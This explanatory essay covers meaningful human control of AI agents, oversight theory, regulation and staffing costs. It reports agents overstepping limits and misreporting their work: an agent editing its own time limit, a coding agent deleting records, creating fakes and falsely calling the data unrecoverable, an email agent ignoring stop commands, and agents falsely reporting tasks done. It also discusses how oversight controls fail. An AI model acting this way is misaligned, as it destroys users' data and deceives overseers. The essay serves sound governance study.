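# Meaningful human control of AI agents, and the reviewers, time and money it takes

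## What it means for a person to control an AI agent

An AI agent is a system in which a language model turns a goal into steps and carries them out with tools such as files, browsers, code or payments. People have meaningful human control of an agent when their reasons shape what it does and an informed person can answer for its actions. The phrase comes from the diplomatic debate about autonomous weapons. Philosophers later extended it to self-driving cars, and researchers now apply it to agents that handle correspondence, write software or analyse laboratory data.

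Organisations often respond to worries about automation by putting a person "in the loop" to approve or watch what the system does. This is less reassuring with AI agents, which act in many small steps, often faster than a person can read them. Someone who approves each step may still have little influence on where the steps lead. Researchers disagree about how far good design can fix this, and about whether the main obstacle is the technology or the staff, time and money that organisations will spend on review. Both disputes depend on what "control" means, and researchers define it in several ways.

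### From a goal to an action

Suppose a company asks an agent to pay the month's supplier invoices. The language model reads the request and any background it has, then makes a plan: open the mailbox, find the invoices, compare each one with a purchase order, and schedule the payments. To carry out the plan, the model writes a request to use a tool. Software around the model runs the tool and returns the result, and the model then picks the next step or changes the plan. Each step that reads or changes something outside the model is an action, and paying one invoice may take ten actions.

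Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer for the research institute Data & Society, point out that the user of an AI agent delegates discretion as well as labour. Discretion here is the judgement about which procedure to follow. An agent chooses the steps it performs, whereas a spreadsheet macro performs steps that a person chose. An error can therefore enter when the model turns the goal into a plan and again when the software turns the plan into actions. Passi and Singh call the resulting difference between what the user asked for and what the agent does the goal-plan-execution gap. One of their examples is the AI Scientist, a system for automating research that Sakana AI introduced in 2024. When its experiments ran past the researchers' time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments run faster, as the researchers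 wanted.

### In, on and over the loop

The "loop" is the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. A person in the loop approves each action. A person on the loop watches and can step in. A person over the loop sets goals and limits beforehand and reviews the overall results.

Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front, illustrates all three positions. If the system proposed each change of speed and waited for the driver to approve it, the driver would be in the loop. In the cars now sold, the system brakes and accelerates by itself while the driver watches, ready to take over, so the driver is on the loop. A fleet manager who sets a top speed and a minimum gap for all the company's cars, and later reads the trip records, is over the loop.

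Whether a person counts as "in the loop" depends on where the loop is drawn. DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer writing about military policy, illustrates this with cruise control in *The End of the Loop*. The driver watches the system manage the speed, but also steers and decides when to switch the system on. If the loop is drawn around driving as a whole, rather than speed control alone, the driver is in it.

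His more serious complaint is that the labels set no threshold for the quality of human involvement. An inattentive operator counts as in the loop just as much as an alert one. He gives the example of the Army's C-RAM, a gun system that detects, tracks and fires at incoming rockets and mortar rounds. A human operator certifies the target, but has so little time that one former operator described the task as near the limit of human reaction. The labels therefore describe a person's position in the process, and we need another test for whether that position gives the person control.

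### A theory of control from the weapons debate

That test began as a slogan, "meaningful human control", which Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, brought into the debate about weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention in 2013. The group held that humans, not computers and their algorithms, should remain in control of decisions about lethal force and so remain morally responsible for them. In a 2014 paper, which DiNapoli cites, it added that, for example, a person who presses a "fire" button every time a light comes on, with no other information, does not control the weapon.

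The principle won wide support, but people did not agree on what it meant. Some scholars held that careful planning under NATO's existing targeting procedures would preserve control. Others held that a person must make a decision close to the time of each attack. There is now a similar disagreement about office software, over whether limits set in advance can amount to control or whether someone has to look at each action.

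*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) aims to give designers and policy-makers a more exact account of meaningful human control. It first explains why having a person in the loop is not enough. That person may be able to influence one part of a process but not a more important part, or may lack the information to use their influence well. Even a person whose decisions change the result may be unable to respond properly under the circumstances, or may not understand what the system can do.

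Their own account starts from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, roughly, people control an action when it flows from their own capacity to recognise reasons and act on them. Nothing in the theory requires a special human power that escapes ordinary causes. Handing a decision to a machine therefore does not by itself end human responsibility, and the question becomes what the machine and the people around it must be like. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give two necessary conditions:

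- Tracking: the system can respond both to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it and to the relevant facts in the environment where it operates.
- Tracing: the design of the system makes it possible always to trace the outcome of its operations back to at least one person along the chain of design and operation.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, restate the tracking and tracing conditions for agents. A system tracks a reason only if it would behave differently were the reason different. Suppose the finance director learns that a supplier is under investigation and wants payments to it to stop. An agent that tracks her reasons stops paying. An agent that would have paid the same suppliers whatever she thought does not track her reasons, even if it happens to pay the right ones. Tracing requires that the person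 to whom the system's conduct is traced understands what the system can do and is in a position to bear moral responsibility for that conduct.

Tracking leaves open whose reasons count, and which of them. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later distinguished proximal reasons, which are closely tied to a single act, from distal reasons, such as plans, values and the commitments that come with a role. A self-driving car may respond to every reason to brake or merge and still not follow the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) describes the purpose of meaningful human control as avoiding responsibility gaps, situations in which no moral agent is responsible for what a system did. According to Baum and colleagues, Veluwenkamp also argues that a system should track considerations that really count for or against an act,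 not whatever motivates its user. A clerk who wants an empty queue before lunch has a motive for paying everything in it. An agent that responded to that motive would be obeying the clerk, but few people would say that the company had its payments under control.

Tracing is difficult too, because people tend to stop at the nearest human and can miss others whose choices mattered more. In 2017 the US destroyer John S. McCain collided with an oil tanker in the Singapore Strait, killing ten sailors. The Navy's investigation, as DiNapoli recounts, blamed the crew, and the Navy charged the captain with homicide. But the National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the ship's new touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely.

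Neither condition requires a person to hold a particular position in or around the loop. An agent could in principle meet both without anyone approving its individual actions, and a system could fail both even if a person approved every action.

### What the overseer needs

Tracking and tracing describe a whole arrangement of people and machines. Other researchers start from the individual overseer, whose job is to watch, check, correct or stop an automated system. Sarah Sterz, Kevin Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that this person needs enough causal power over the system and its effects, suitable access to knowledge of the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions for the role. The last two are easy to forget. An overseer with all the necessary controls and information can still fail if a ten-hour shift has worn down their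 self-control, or if a bonus tied to throughput gives them a reason to rush.

Passi and Singh draw a different set of four requirements from their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. Overseers need knowledge of what the system can do and how it fails. They need observation of its intermediate steps and assumptions as well as its final output. They need control, meaning the ability to direct the work, for instance by restricting tools and data or requiring confirmation for certain actions. They also need intervention, the ability to pause, redirect, undo or shut down the work before errors compound. Intervention depends on the other three, since a pause button is of little use to someone who cannot tell when to press it.

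Passi and Singh found that the products they examined emphasized intervention and, to some extent, control, but put much less emphasis on knowledge and observation. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it assured users that they were always in control because the system would ask permission before consequential actions and they could interrupt it at any time. Both assurances are about intervention. One practical reason for the imbalance, according to Passi and Singh, is that a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done.

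Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, reviewed how management scholars, engineers and AI researchers use the words "oversight" and "control" and found that the two are conflated. They propose reserving "control" for operational measures that people take before or during a system's operation to prevent failure. They use "oversight" for either a review after the fact or a policy and governance function, which serves to detect failures, repair them or create incentives to avoid future ones. Under these definitions, requiring approval before a payment is control, and auditing last month's payments is oversight. They note that oversight can prevent harm only where it connects to some form of control. An alarm, for example, can prevent harm only if the person it alerts can stop the system.

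Most writers on agents do not keep to this division. Baum and colleagues, for example, use "oversight" for rules that a person sets before the agent starts, which Manheim and Homewood would class as control. It is simplest to use "oversight" for the work people do and "control" for the influence that work gives them. This distinction is useful in practice because an organisation that documents a great deal of oversight must still show that it produced any control.

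European law turns several of these needs into duties. Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, note that many agents may fall outside that class and that lawmakers have put off the high-risk duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Where the article does apply, the provider must build the system so that the people who oversee it can:

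- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, including for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure.

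The oversight measures must be in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and its context of use. Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence. The five abilities listed in Article 14 overlap heavily with what Passi and Singh ask for, and with what Sterz and colleagues ask for. The list omits time, although someone with ten seconds per decision can hardly interpret an output, let alone reverse it.

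### Why agents strain these conditions

All of these accounts work best where a system produces a distinct output that a person can consider before anything happens, as when a loan officer decides whether to accept a program's score for an application. With an agent, there is either no such moment or there are hundreds. Baum and colleagues illustrate the dilemma with an invented secretary agent that handles correspondence for the head of a research group. It sorts messages, drafts replies, and accepts or declines meetings, processing dozens of items an hour. If the head approves each item, she is doing the secretary's work herself, but if she reads only weekly summaries, she sees patterns too late and in too little detail.

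The summaries matter because a pattern of actions can be harmful even when no single action is. Suppose the agent declines each meeting for a good local reason, such as a taken slot, a peripheral topic or an unfamiliar person. Over a week the refusals fall mostly on students who want supervision, since students tend to write at short notice while journalists and collaborators book early. The head of the group regards mentoring as a central duty and would reject this pattern at once, though she would probably have approved every refusal individually. In tracking terms, the agent responds to her proximal reasons but misses her distal ones, and an approval button shows her only the proximal ones.

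In a similar real case in 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had Claude run a small shop in its office. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the agent found suppliers and adjusted its stock sensibly, but that it also sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and had lost money by the end of the month. A supervisor who looked at one discount would have seen generosity to a customer. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the AI Act rests on assumptions that fit such systems poorly, including that a system has clear bounds when it goes into use and that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards.

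Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, attributes the problem to a mismatch of levels. Users authorise a task in ordinary language, permissions apply to single operations such as running a command or opening a database, and consequences appear as outcomes. In Huang's example, a log may contain forty-seven approvals without showing where the steps lead. Huang finds that Article 14 requires effective oversight but does not specify at what level, so an organisation might comply by having someone watch the wrong level.

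Observation also becomes harder because there is so much to read. Passi and Singh cite a study in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, was asked which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer it, and the log ran to 7,230 words. A person can check the answer in a minute with a map, but would have to read the whole log, which is as long as a research paper, to check how the agents reached it.

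An agent can reach an acceptable answer by a faulty method, so the method matters too. In the biology laboratory where Passi and Singh did their fieldwork, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct method averages each fly's speed and then averages across the flies, but the agent used a single fly to represent the group. By luck, that fly was close to the true average, so the result fell within the accepted tolerance and the test marked it correct. The researchers found the fault only when they went through the agent's procedure. With another set of flies, the same shortcut could have given a wrong result that looked just as sound.

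Fixed limits help control an AI agent, but some human judgement is also needed. Manheim and Homewood point out that engineers routinely automate things too fast for human supervision, such as the pumps that inject fuel into an engine, and can do so safely because they can define in advance every relevant state and the limits for each. An agent with a browser and a company credit card works in surroundings that nobody can describe so completely.

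### Setting the terms in advance

Baum and colleagues propose to bring that judgement in mainly before the agent acts, which they call anticipatory oversight. Their proposal is the most developed philosophical account so far of what a person over the loop would do. The principal, the person the agent works for, writes a "normative agenda". It sets out what the delegation is for and which purposes take priority; what the agent may do, with which data and towards whom; which broader considerations should guide it when the rules don't cover a case; and when it must stop and hand the matter to a person. The head of the research group would write that supervision of students takes precedence over press requests, that unpublished manuscripts stay inside the group, and that the agent must ask when it has declined the same student twice.

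The agenda then has to constrain what the agent does. Training can dispose the model to follow it, checks within the agent's software can block certain steps, and outside barriers such as restricted accounts, monitors and tripwires can stay in force whatever the model does. After a period of work, the principal reads the record, discovers what she forgot to write down, and revises the agenda. Baum and colleagues describe the process as a spiral, because each round should leave the agenda more complete than the last. They set three requirements for the underlying technology. It must represent the agenda as reasons with exceptions, not merely as a flat list of rules. It must keep records that a person can realistically check against the agenda, and it must adopt revisions quickly and reliably.

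This is a good answer to the problem of patterns because it gives the agent distal reasons to track and the reviewer a standard for judging a week's work as a whole. It also reserves individual review for the cases picked out by triggers set in advance. It amounts to control only if the principal can write an adequate agenda, the agent keeps to it, and someone reads the records. The principal cannot simply assume any of these.

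Writing instructions for an agent is harder than it sounds. Passi and Singh observed scientists who argued at length about how much to tell an agent at the start. With sparse instructions, the agent had to guess at the method and guessed badly, but full instructions took so much thought that little remained to delegate. Baum and colleagues can reply that they ask only for the considerations the principal is able to state now, and leave the rest to revision. That reply works for meetings, where people can use a mistake in March to improve the agenda for April. It is much weaker for a wiped database or a large payment to a fraudster, because the principal learns what to revise only after the loss. Where a single failure is grave and irreversible, the trigger has to be right the first time, and a person has to be available to respond to it.

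Agents have also ignored limits that their users set. Huang retells two incidents from press accounts. An entrepreneur building a product with Replit's coding agent wrote his key constraints in capital letters. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives, created about 4,000 fake user records, and wrongly told him that the deleted data could not be recovered. In the other incident, a researcher at Meta told an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails to archive or delete, but to take no action until she said so. The instruction dropped out of the agent's memory, and it began deleting emails. The stop commands she sent from her phone had no effect, and she had to shut down the process herself.

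Both users had done a simple version of what Baum and colleagues recommend, but the limits they set did not bind the agent. In each case the limit seems to have existed only as text for the model to read. Giving the agent an account without permission to delete would have enforced the limit in both cases. The incidents therefore count against agendas that rely on the model's compliance and favour the outside barriers that the proposal also includes. Such barriers suit rules like "never delete", but it is much less clear how to build one for "give students priority".

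Baum and colleagues cite a study by Natalie Shapira and colleagues (2026) that tested live agents with deliberate attacks and listed eleven kinds of failure, including reporting a task as complete when it was not. This is a problem for any later inspection, since the reviewer may be reading a false report. Baum and colleagues conclude that current technology does not meet their three requirements in any demanding sense. They write that organisations should defer deploying high-risk agents if anticipatory oversight is necessary for them and the requirements cannot be met.

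Reading the records is the most demanding part of the proposal. Baum and colleagues warn that agendas and inspection schedules can become paperwork that satisfies an auditor but changes nothing. They say that a principal without support will fail even if the technology is sound, and that institutions must treat her time and attention as non-negotiable. Anticipatory oversight moves human work from the moment of action to the hours before and after it, and probably reduces the total. Baum and colleagues do not try to settle how many hours of work remain or who will supply them.

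Baum and colleagues also hold that the principal must answer for harm within her role even when she did everything right. Answering here means giving reasons, and she is to blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened. The philosopher David Shoemaker has objected to similar views, arguing that people cannot be answerable for what they had no opportunity to avoid. Baum and colleagues reply, following their co-author Maximilian Kiener, that the principal had an earlier opportunity, when she could take precautions. This is persuasive for a professor who chooses her own assistant and writes its instructions. It is less persuasive for an employee whose company chose the agent, set its permissions and decided how many people would review it, because the company had most of the opportunity to take precautions. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that employers constrain what a principal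 can write, but they leave for later work the cases where the principal is itself an institution, which will include a large share of the agents used at work.

### Five conditions, and an agent that pays invoices

A shorter test comes out of these accounts. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who took part in the weapons debate from early on, wrote in 2012 that a lethal decision is legitimate only if a trained, well-informed and accountable person has enough time to deliberate. With additions from the later work, a person has meaningful control over an agent only with:

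- information about what the agent has done and is about to do, in a readable form, including patterns across many actions;
- time to consider it before the effects become irreversible;
- competence in the task itself and in the ways the agent tends to fail;
- authority to refuse, without a penalty for using it;
- a means of changing the outcome that works whether or not the agent cooperates.

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay suppliers, and a clerk must approve every payment. The agent sends her three hundred requests a day on top of her other duties, and each shows only a name, an amount and a button to approve it. She cannot see the purchase order, or the email in which a supplier seems to announce a new bank account. Nobody has told her what kinds of invoice the agent misreads. Her manager counts late payments against the department, so she has to explain each refusal. When she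 does refuse, the agent submits the invoice again the next morning and a colleague approves it. A fraudster who poses as a supplier collects eleven payments, each too small to stand out and each recorded as approved. The clerk was in the loop throughout, but the agent did not track her reasons, because the money would have gone out even if she had had doubts. The records lead back to someone who never had the chance to understand what she was approving.

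In the other company, most payments go out without anyone looking at them first. The finance manager has set rules, and the bank's software enforces them independently of the agent. The agent may pay an invoice without asking only if the invoice matches an order and a delivery note, the company has paid that bank account before, and the supplier's total for the month stays under a cap. Any other invoice stays unpaid until a person decides what to do with it.

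A clerk who knows the suppliers receives about fifteen invoices a day and has two hours to review them, or eight minutes each. She sees the order, the invoice and the reason for the referral together. If a bank account has changed, she calls the supplier on the number already on file, which stops the fraudster's first invoice. Her refusal is final unless the manager overrules it under his own name. Payments leave in a single batch at five o'clock, so she can withdraw one she approved that morning. She can also cut off the agent's access to the bank without sending the agent a message.

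On Fridays the manager reads the total paid to each supplier and a sample of the payments that nobody reviewed. One week he notices that small firms are being paid last because the agent sets aside the scanned invoices they send, so he changes the rule. A false invoice could still get past these controls if it was for a plausible sum, from a supplier the company already pays, and against a real order. The manager chose the cap and the sample size, and he would have to explain those choices if that happened.

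## The claim that weak oversight is a political and budgetary choice

Several researchers and commentators think people oversee AI agents badly mainly because institutions have chosen speed and thin staffing, and that institutions could choose differently. The two companies in the invoice example could have bought the same agent, but only one had control of it, because of what its managers had decided.

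This view is a response to the common claim that humans cannot keep up with machines. Martin Monperrus, a software researcher, argues that a competent developer writes a few hundred lines of careful code a day, while a language model generates as much in seconds. He says review works only when producer and evaluator run at similar speeds, so a pipeline in which AI generates at machine speed and people verify at human speed "will never work". The speeds do differ, but the two sides dispute whether all of the machine's output has to reach the reviewer as fast as the machine produces it.

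### The argument in steps

A model has a maximum pace, but people decide how many agents to run, how much work to give them and where they must wait. Zechner (2026), in *Thoughts on slowing the fuck down*, advises programmers to cap the code that an agent writes each day "in line with your ability to actually review the code". Zechner built the software framework behind OpenClaw, the agent that deleted the Meta researcher's emails. He writes that human programmers also make mistakes, but slowly enough that someone feels the trouble and repairs it, whereas a team of agents lets small errors pile up before anyone notices. Willison (2026), in a short post with the same title, agrees that changes a team would once have considered over weeks now land in hours. He is less sure about Zechner's advice to write a system's architecture by hand.

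Another programmer, Armin Ronacher, uses queues to make the point. In February 2026, the OpenClaw project had more than 2,500 proposed changes waiting for review. Ronacher argues that only two remedies keep a system running when work arrives faster than people can process it, and a project can decide to use either one: backpressure, which makes the source slow down, or load shedding, which turns some of the work away.

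Someone decides how much time, training and authority reviewers get. In the invoice example, three hundred requests at eight minutes each would take forty hours a day, or five full-time clerks. The company left the job to one clerk who had other duties. It had decided not to hire four more clerks or send her fewer requests. FedScoop's *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance*, an opinion piece about US federal agencies, traces such decisions to procurement and deployment policy. If a system goes into use before any official has the power to suspend it, a reviewer who later spots a fault has nobody to take it to.

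People can change both the agent's speed and the reviewers' working conditions, so "humans cannot keep up" is an incomplete claim. The full claim is "our reviewers cannot keep up with the rate at which we run this agent in the hours we have budgeted", which describes a decision. *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, by a contributor to the EU discussion platform Futurium, describes how that decision becomes hidden. An organisation deploys an unstable system at machine speed. When its reviewers visibly fall behind, it stops treating the failure as a fault in the system, treats it instead as a problem of scaling up oversight, and buys automated oversight.

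Weak oversight may arise without a deliberate decision. Osmani, in *Agentic Code Review*, cites data from the firm Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. As teams moved from low to high use of AI, median review duration rose by 441.5 per cent, and changes merged with no review rose by 31.3 per cent. Osmani finds the second figure the hardest to dismiss "because nobody chose it". Reviewers could not keep up with the volume of code, so some was merged unreviewed.

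Supporters of the thesis could reply that a team can set its software to refuse unreviewed changes and ask its agents for fewer changes, so managers who see the figures and leave the settings alone have made a choice. That argument is fair for those managers, but less convincing for a team that gradually came to accept unreviewed changes without anyone counting them. The thesis is more defensible as a claim about what institutions could change than about what anyone intended.

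### A strong form and a weak form

The strong form of this claim is that no technical constraint prevents people from keeping meaningful control of any agent that anyone wants to run, given enough money and patience. The weak form is that technical and cognitive limits exist, but present practice falls far short of what they allow, and institutions chose to leave it there.

In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) distinguish inherent from induced scarcity of time in the use of systems that advise commanders but leave the decision to them. Their example of inherent scarcity is nuclear early warning. A missile typically takes less than thirty minutes from launch to impact, and spending more money will not lengthen that time. Some planners hope that AI will detect launches faster and so give leaders more time to think.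 Amoroso and colleagues doubt this, because even a very accurate system may occasionally raise a false alarm. Leaders would have to check the report before acting on it, which could use up the time saved.

A possible example of induced scarcity is the Israeli military's reported use of AI to propose bombing targets in Gaza. The account comes from anonymous sources in two magazines, +972 and Local Call. They said that automation raised output from fifty targets a year to a hundred a day, and that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. One source reported normally spending about twenty seconds on a target, enough to confirm that the person the system had marked was male. If the account is accurate, commanders imposed most of this pressure themselves. Reviewing a hundred targets a day for an hour each would take thirteen analysts on eight-hour shifts, which a modern army can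 supply.

The strong form of the claim fails for early warning and for the C-RAM gun, whose operator has only moments before a mortar round lands. States did choose to build weapons that leave so little time, but that is an argument for arms control and does not help the officer on duty.

None of the writers named so far defends the strong form, so the weak form is the one that needs testing. The texts that come closest to the strong form are about war. In Oxford Political Review's *Governing Acceleration*, Anisha Mohammed, a student of politics, philosophy and economics, calls acceleration "a political choice". If political control erodes, she writes, it will be because institutions failed to preserve time, scrutiny and independence. She argues that technology does not dictate how political authority responds to it, which can be true even if nobody can supervise some systems well. *Agentic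 warfare and the role of the human*, from the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, also describes agentic warfare as a choice that policy, law and ethics can constrain. It asks designers to treat the human role as "a core design principle" and not as a "legacy constraint". But it also warns of neural networks whose reasoning operators cannot grasp, and of systems that appear compliant in tests and behave differently in use. Zechner, too, describes a limit that managers cannot remove, which is that agents miss more of the relevant code as a codebase grows.

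### What the market rewards

One reason institutions choose weak oversight, according to Passi and Singh, is that market incentives often reward "seamless completion over inspectable work". Companies market agents on how little friction they cause, but oversight requires points where a person can inspect, contest, redirect or halt the work, and these add friction. Passi and Singh see the same ambition to reduce friction in Jack Dorsey and Roelof Botha's essay *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, which imagines AI agents coordinating a company's work and reducing the need for human managers.

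Passi and Singh argue that an organisation that adopts an imperfect agent has a choice. It can pay for thorough reviews, records, override rights and fixed decision points, or it can leave its workflows as they are and name whoever is nearby as the person in charge. They want organisations that require oversight to provide dedicated time, training and staff for it, and to specify who may halt an agent, revoke its credentials or demand a rerun. They also want organisations to recognise oversight as part of the job instead of adding it to an already full one.

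Passi and Singh's work counts against any strong form of this claim. They write that the mismatch between an agent's speed and human attention creates "structural barriers" to monitoring it in real time, and they expect agents to keep failing sometimes, however good they become. The biologists they observed cared about method and were looking for the agents' faults, yet still found the work hard to check. This is good evidence that review is difficult, but only indirect evidence that institutions skimp on it, since the laboratory was not a business under pressure to send out invoices.

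### The moral crumple zone

Passi and Singh warn that users who lack time and authority become "liability sponges" or "moral crumple zones". The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish developed the idea of the crumple zone, most fully in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a highly automated system, the human operator can protect the system by taking the moral and legal blame for a failure over which they had limited control. The term means more than scapegoating, according to an early account in Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016), because automated systems deflect responsibility systematically. People focus on the person at the controls and overlook those who act through the automation, such as designers and managers.

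One of Elish's cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water, and then a relief valve jammed open. The control room had no direct gauge of the critical water level, so the operators inferred it from a different tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers reported human error, but the pipe had been giving trouble for weeks and the managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor. Workers had also been told to cut corners when testing valves and recording the tests, which saved the managers money and time.

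The operators made the accident worse, and Elish does not excuse them, but she objects to an account that leaves out the control room's designers, the managers and the regulators. The captain of the John S. McCain was in a similar position to the operators.

The crumple zone gives companies a motive to choose weak oversight. A company that expects the nearest employee to take the blame has less reason to pay for review that works, since a nominal overseer costs little and is useful after an accident. Elish's evidence does not go quite that far. She writes that operators end up in this position "accidentally or intentionally", and her history shows who was blamed but not what managers were thinking when they set the budget. She also draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who called Three Mile Island a "normal accident", meaning that systems with so many tightly connected parts will sometimes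 fail whoever runs them. If Perrow is right, better staffing would have prevented some of what went wrong at the plant but could not have ruled out an accident.

Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Amoroso and colleagues quote, seem to disagree. They say an operator who overrides a system will be blamed if the override goes wrong, whereas one who accepts bad advice can blame the machine. Both accounts can be true, because an operator may defer to the system to avoid blame and still be blamed after a disaster.

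### Overseers' needs and agents' capabilities

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, make the most direct demand on developers, which is to give overseers' needs the same importance as an agent's capability. They observe that developers judge agents largely by speed, accuracy and throughput, and treat oversight as separate from the system's quality. Taken literally, their demand means that a team would regard an agent whose users cannot follow it as defective, just as it would an agent that fails half its tasks. (Passi also co-wrote the primer with Singh, so the two works are not independent.)

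Mitchell and colleagues consider this urgent because "oversight degrades the overseer," meaning that people who leave work to a machine lose some of the skill and attention they need to check it. They also suspect that training makes this worse. Developers commonly train models on human feedback and count users' approvals as a sign of success. If a tired user quickly approves a fluent plan and developers train on that approval, the model may learn to write plans that are easy to approve without scrutiny, and the next user may look even less closely. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and have not measured it. Their remedies, including planted errors, rest breaks and the removal of output targets, mostly require someone's money or permission. But they also accept that overseers must often follow more than a person can, so they too support only the weak form of the claim.

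Mitchell and colleagues reply to three objections. One is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines and autocomplete. They answer that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, so the user has to follow the agent's plan as it unfolds. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust, and that models that reason better can make more errors with tools, such as inventing one that does not exist. They also cite users' own reports of failing attention and a study of brain activity. This evidence is the weakest part of their reply, because the self-reports come from people who chose to complain, and the participants in the brain study were writing essays, not supervising agents.

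Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. But they reply that explanations can be wrong or can anchor the reader's judgement, and that no interface can remove the fatigue of a long session or give a reviewer expertise she lacks. This reply matters most for the claim that weak oversight is a political and budgetary choice, because an employer controls hours, rest and hiring even when it buys the agent from someone else.

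The last objection is that alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues respond that this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, while laws and safety frameworks already require oversight. They also argue that an agent serving people whose needs conflict will always fail someone. Users often prefer confident and agreeable output even when it makes them less sceptical, so developers who train on users' preferences would have to check approvals against some independent measure of how well people were overseeing. These arguments are convincing about the present, but they do not settle how much review will be worth paying for if failures become much rarer, and an employer could accept all of them and still plan to cut the reviewers in five years.

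### Targets that wear down officials' judgement

Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, applies the thesis to government. US states including Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana are developing rules for public-sector AI based on inventories, impact assessments and mandatory human review. Spatola welcomes them but fears that lawmakers will confuse the presence of a human with human judgement. Review becomes "procedural theater" where time is short, managers set productivity targets and superiors approve of standard answers. In those conditions it is rational for an official to rely on the system, because questioning it is more trouble than it seems to be worth.

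Suppose an official decides benefit claims with the help of a system that recommends an answer to each. Accepting a recommendation takes her five minutes, and checking one properly takes thirty. If she has to decide forty claims in an eight-hour day, she has time to check eleven. If the target rises to ninety, she has time to check one. The manager who raises the target therefore decides how much of the system's work gets checked, even if he presents the change only as a matter of productivity and the official keeps her full legal power to disagree with the system.

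Spatola bases his account partly on his own experiments, in which people who had grown used to direct answers later missed even obvious errors. It is plausible that officials in a benefits office would do the same, but this is an inference from the experiments. He proposes that agencies check this by testing whether their officials can still detect a system's failures after long exposure to it. An agency that declined to run such a test would clearly be making a choice.

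### The case for deliberate friction

An institution that can choose its speed can also slow down, and militaries sometimes do. Stewart and Hinds, a military adviser and a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, wrote in 2023 about "tactical patience", the practice of slowing an operation to spare civilians. They argue that extra time lets people see and understand more, and develop more options, including not attacking.

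Enthusiasts for military AI reply that machines can speed up the early steps and leave more time for the final decision. Stewart and Hinds think this misunderstands how that time is used. Officers come to understand a situation by working through the plan, and an officer who receives a finished plan has missed that process. Some observation also cannot be sped up, because learning how civilians move around a street requires watching them do it. After a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the responsible commander said that his forces had not had "the luxury of time" to establish such a pattern. The case illustrates the value of time, but it is less clear that more was available in the middle of an evacuation, so the shortage may have been unavoidable.

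Mohammed suggests that institutions require human review at points of escalation, impose fixed delays before especially risky decisions, and set up independent teams to challenge an algorithm's recommendations. She says leaders must be ready to accept the strategic and reputational harm of going slower. Amoroso and colleagues also want systems that slow people down where the stakes are high, ideally under a treaty, though they concede that relations between the major powers make a treaty unlikely soon.

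In civil work the stakes are usually lower, and delay usually does less harm. Passi and Singh call friction "the practical machinery of governability", and count documentation, approvals, reviews and deliberation as forms of it. The second invoice company's five o'clock payment batch and Zechner's daily cap on code are also friction of this kind. But friction can also weaken oversight. A manager who adds an approval prompt to every action will produce approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes from approving many requests, and reviewers will end up in the same position as the clerk with her three hundred buttons. The political argument establishes that somebody has to be willing to go slower, but it doesn't settle which actions should wait.

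### What the claim must show

The weak form does not require that people read everything an agent does. It does require four things to be true of a wide range of agents that organisations actually use:

- Engineers can build review that fits agents, so that a person sees what matters in a readable form and can stop an action before it takes effect.
- Organisations can find enough reviewers to give each case the time it needs, at a speed that still makes the agent worth running.
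- Reviewers who have time, training and authority catch many more errors than reviewers who lack them. A regulation can guarantee the possibility of intervention, as the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) puts it, but not that the person intervening can tell when it is warranted. If well-supported reviewers miss nearly as much as hurried ones, the thin staffing is still a choice, but changing it would achieve little.
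- Somebody can pay for all this and stay in business. If a company that slows down loses its customers to one that does not, the choice is open only to a government, or to an industry acting together.

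## Three rival accounts of why oversight falls short

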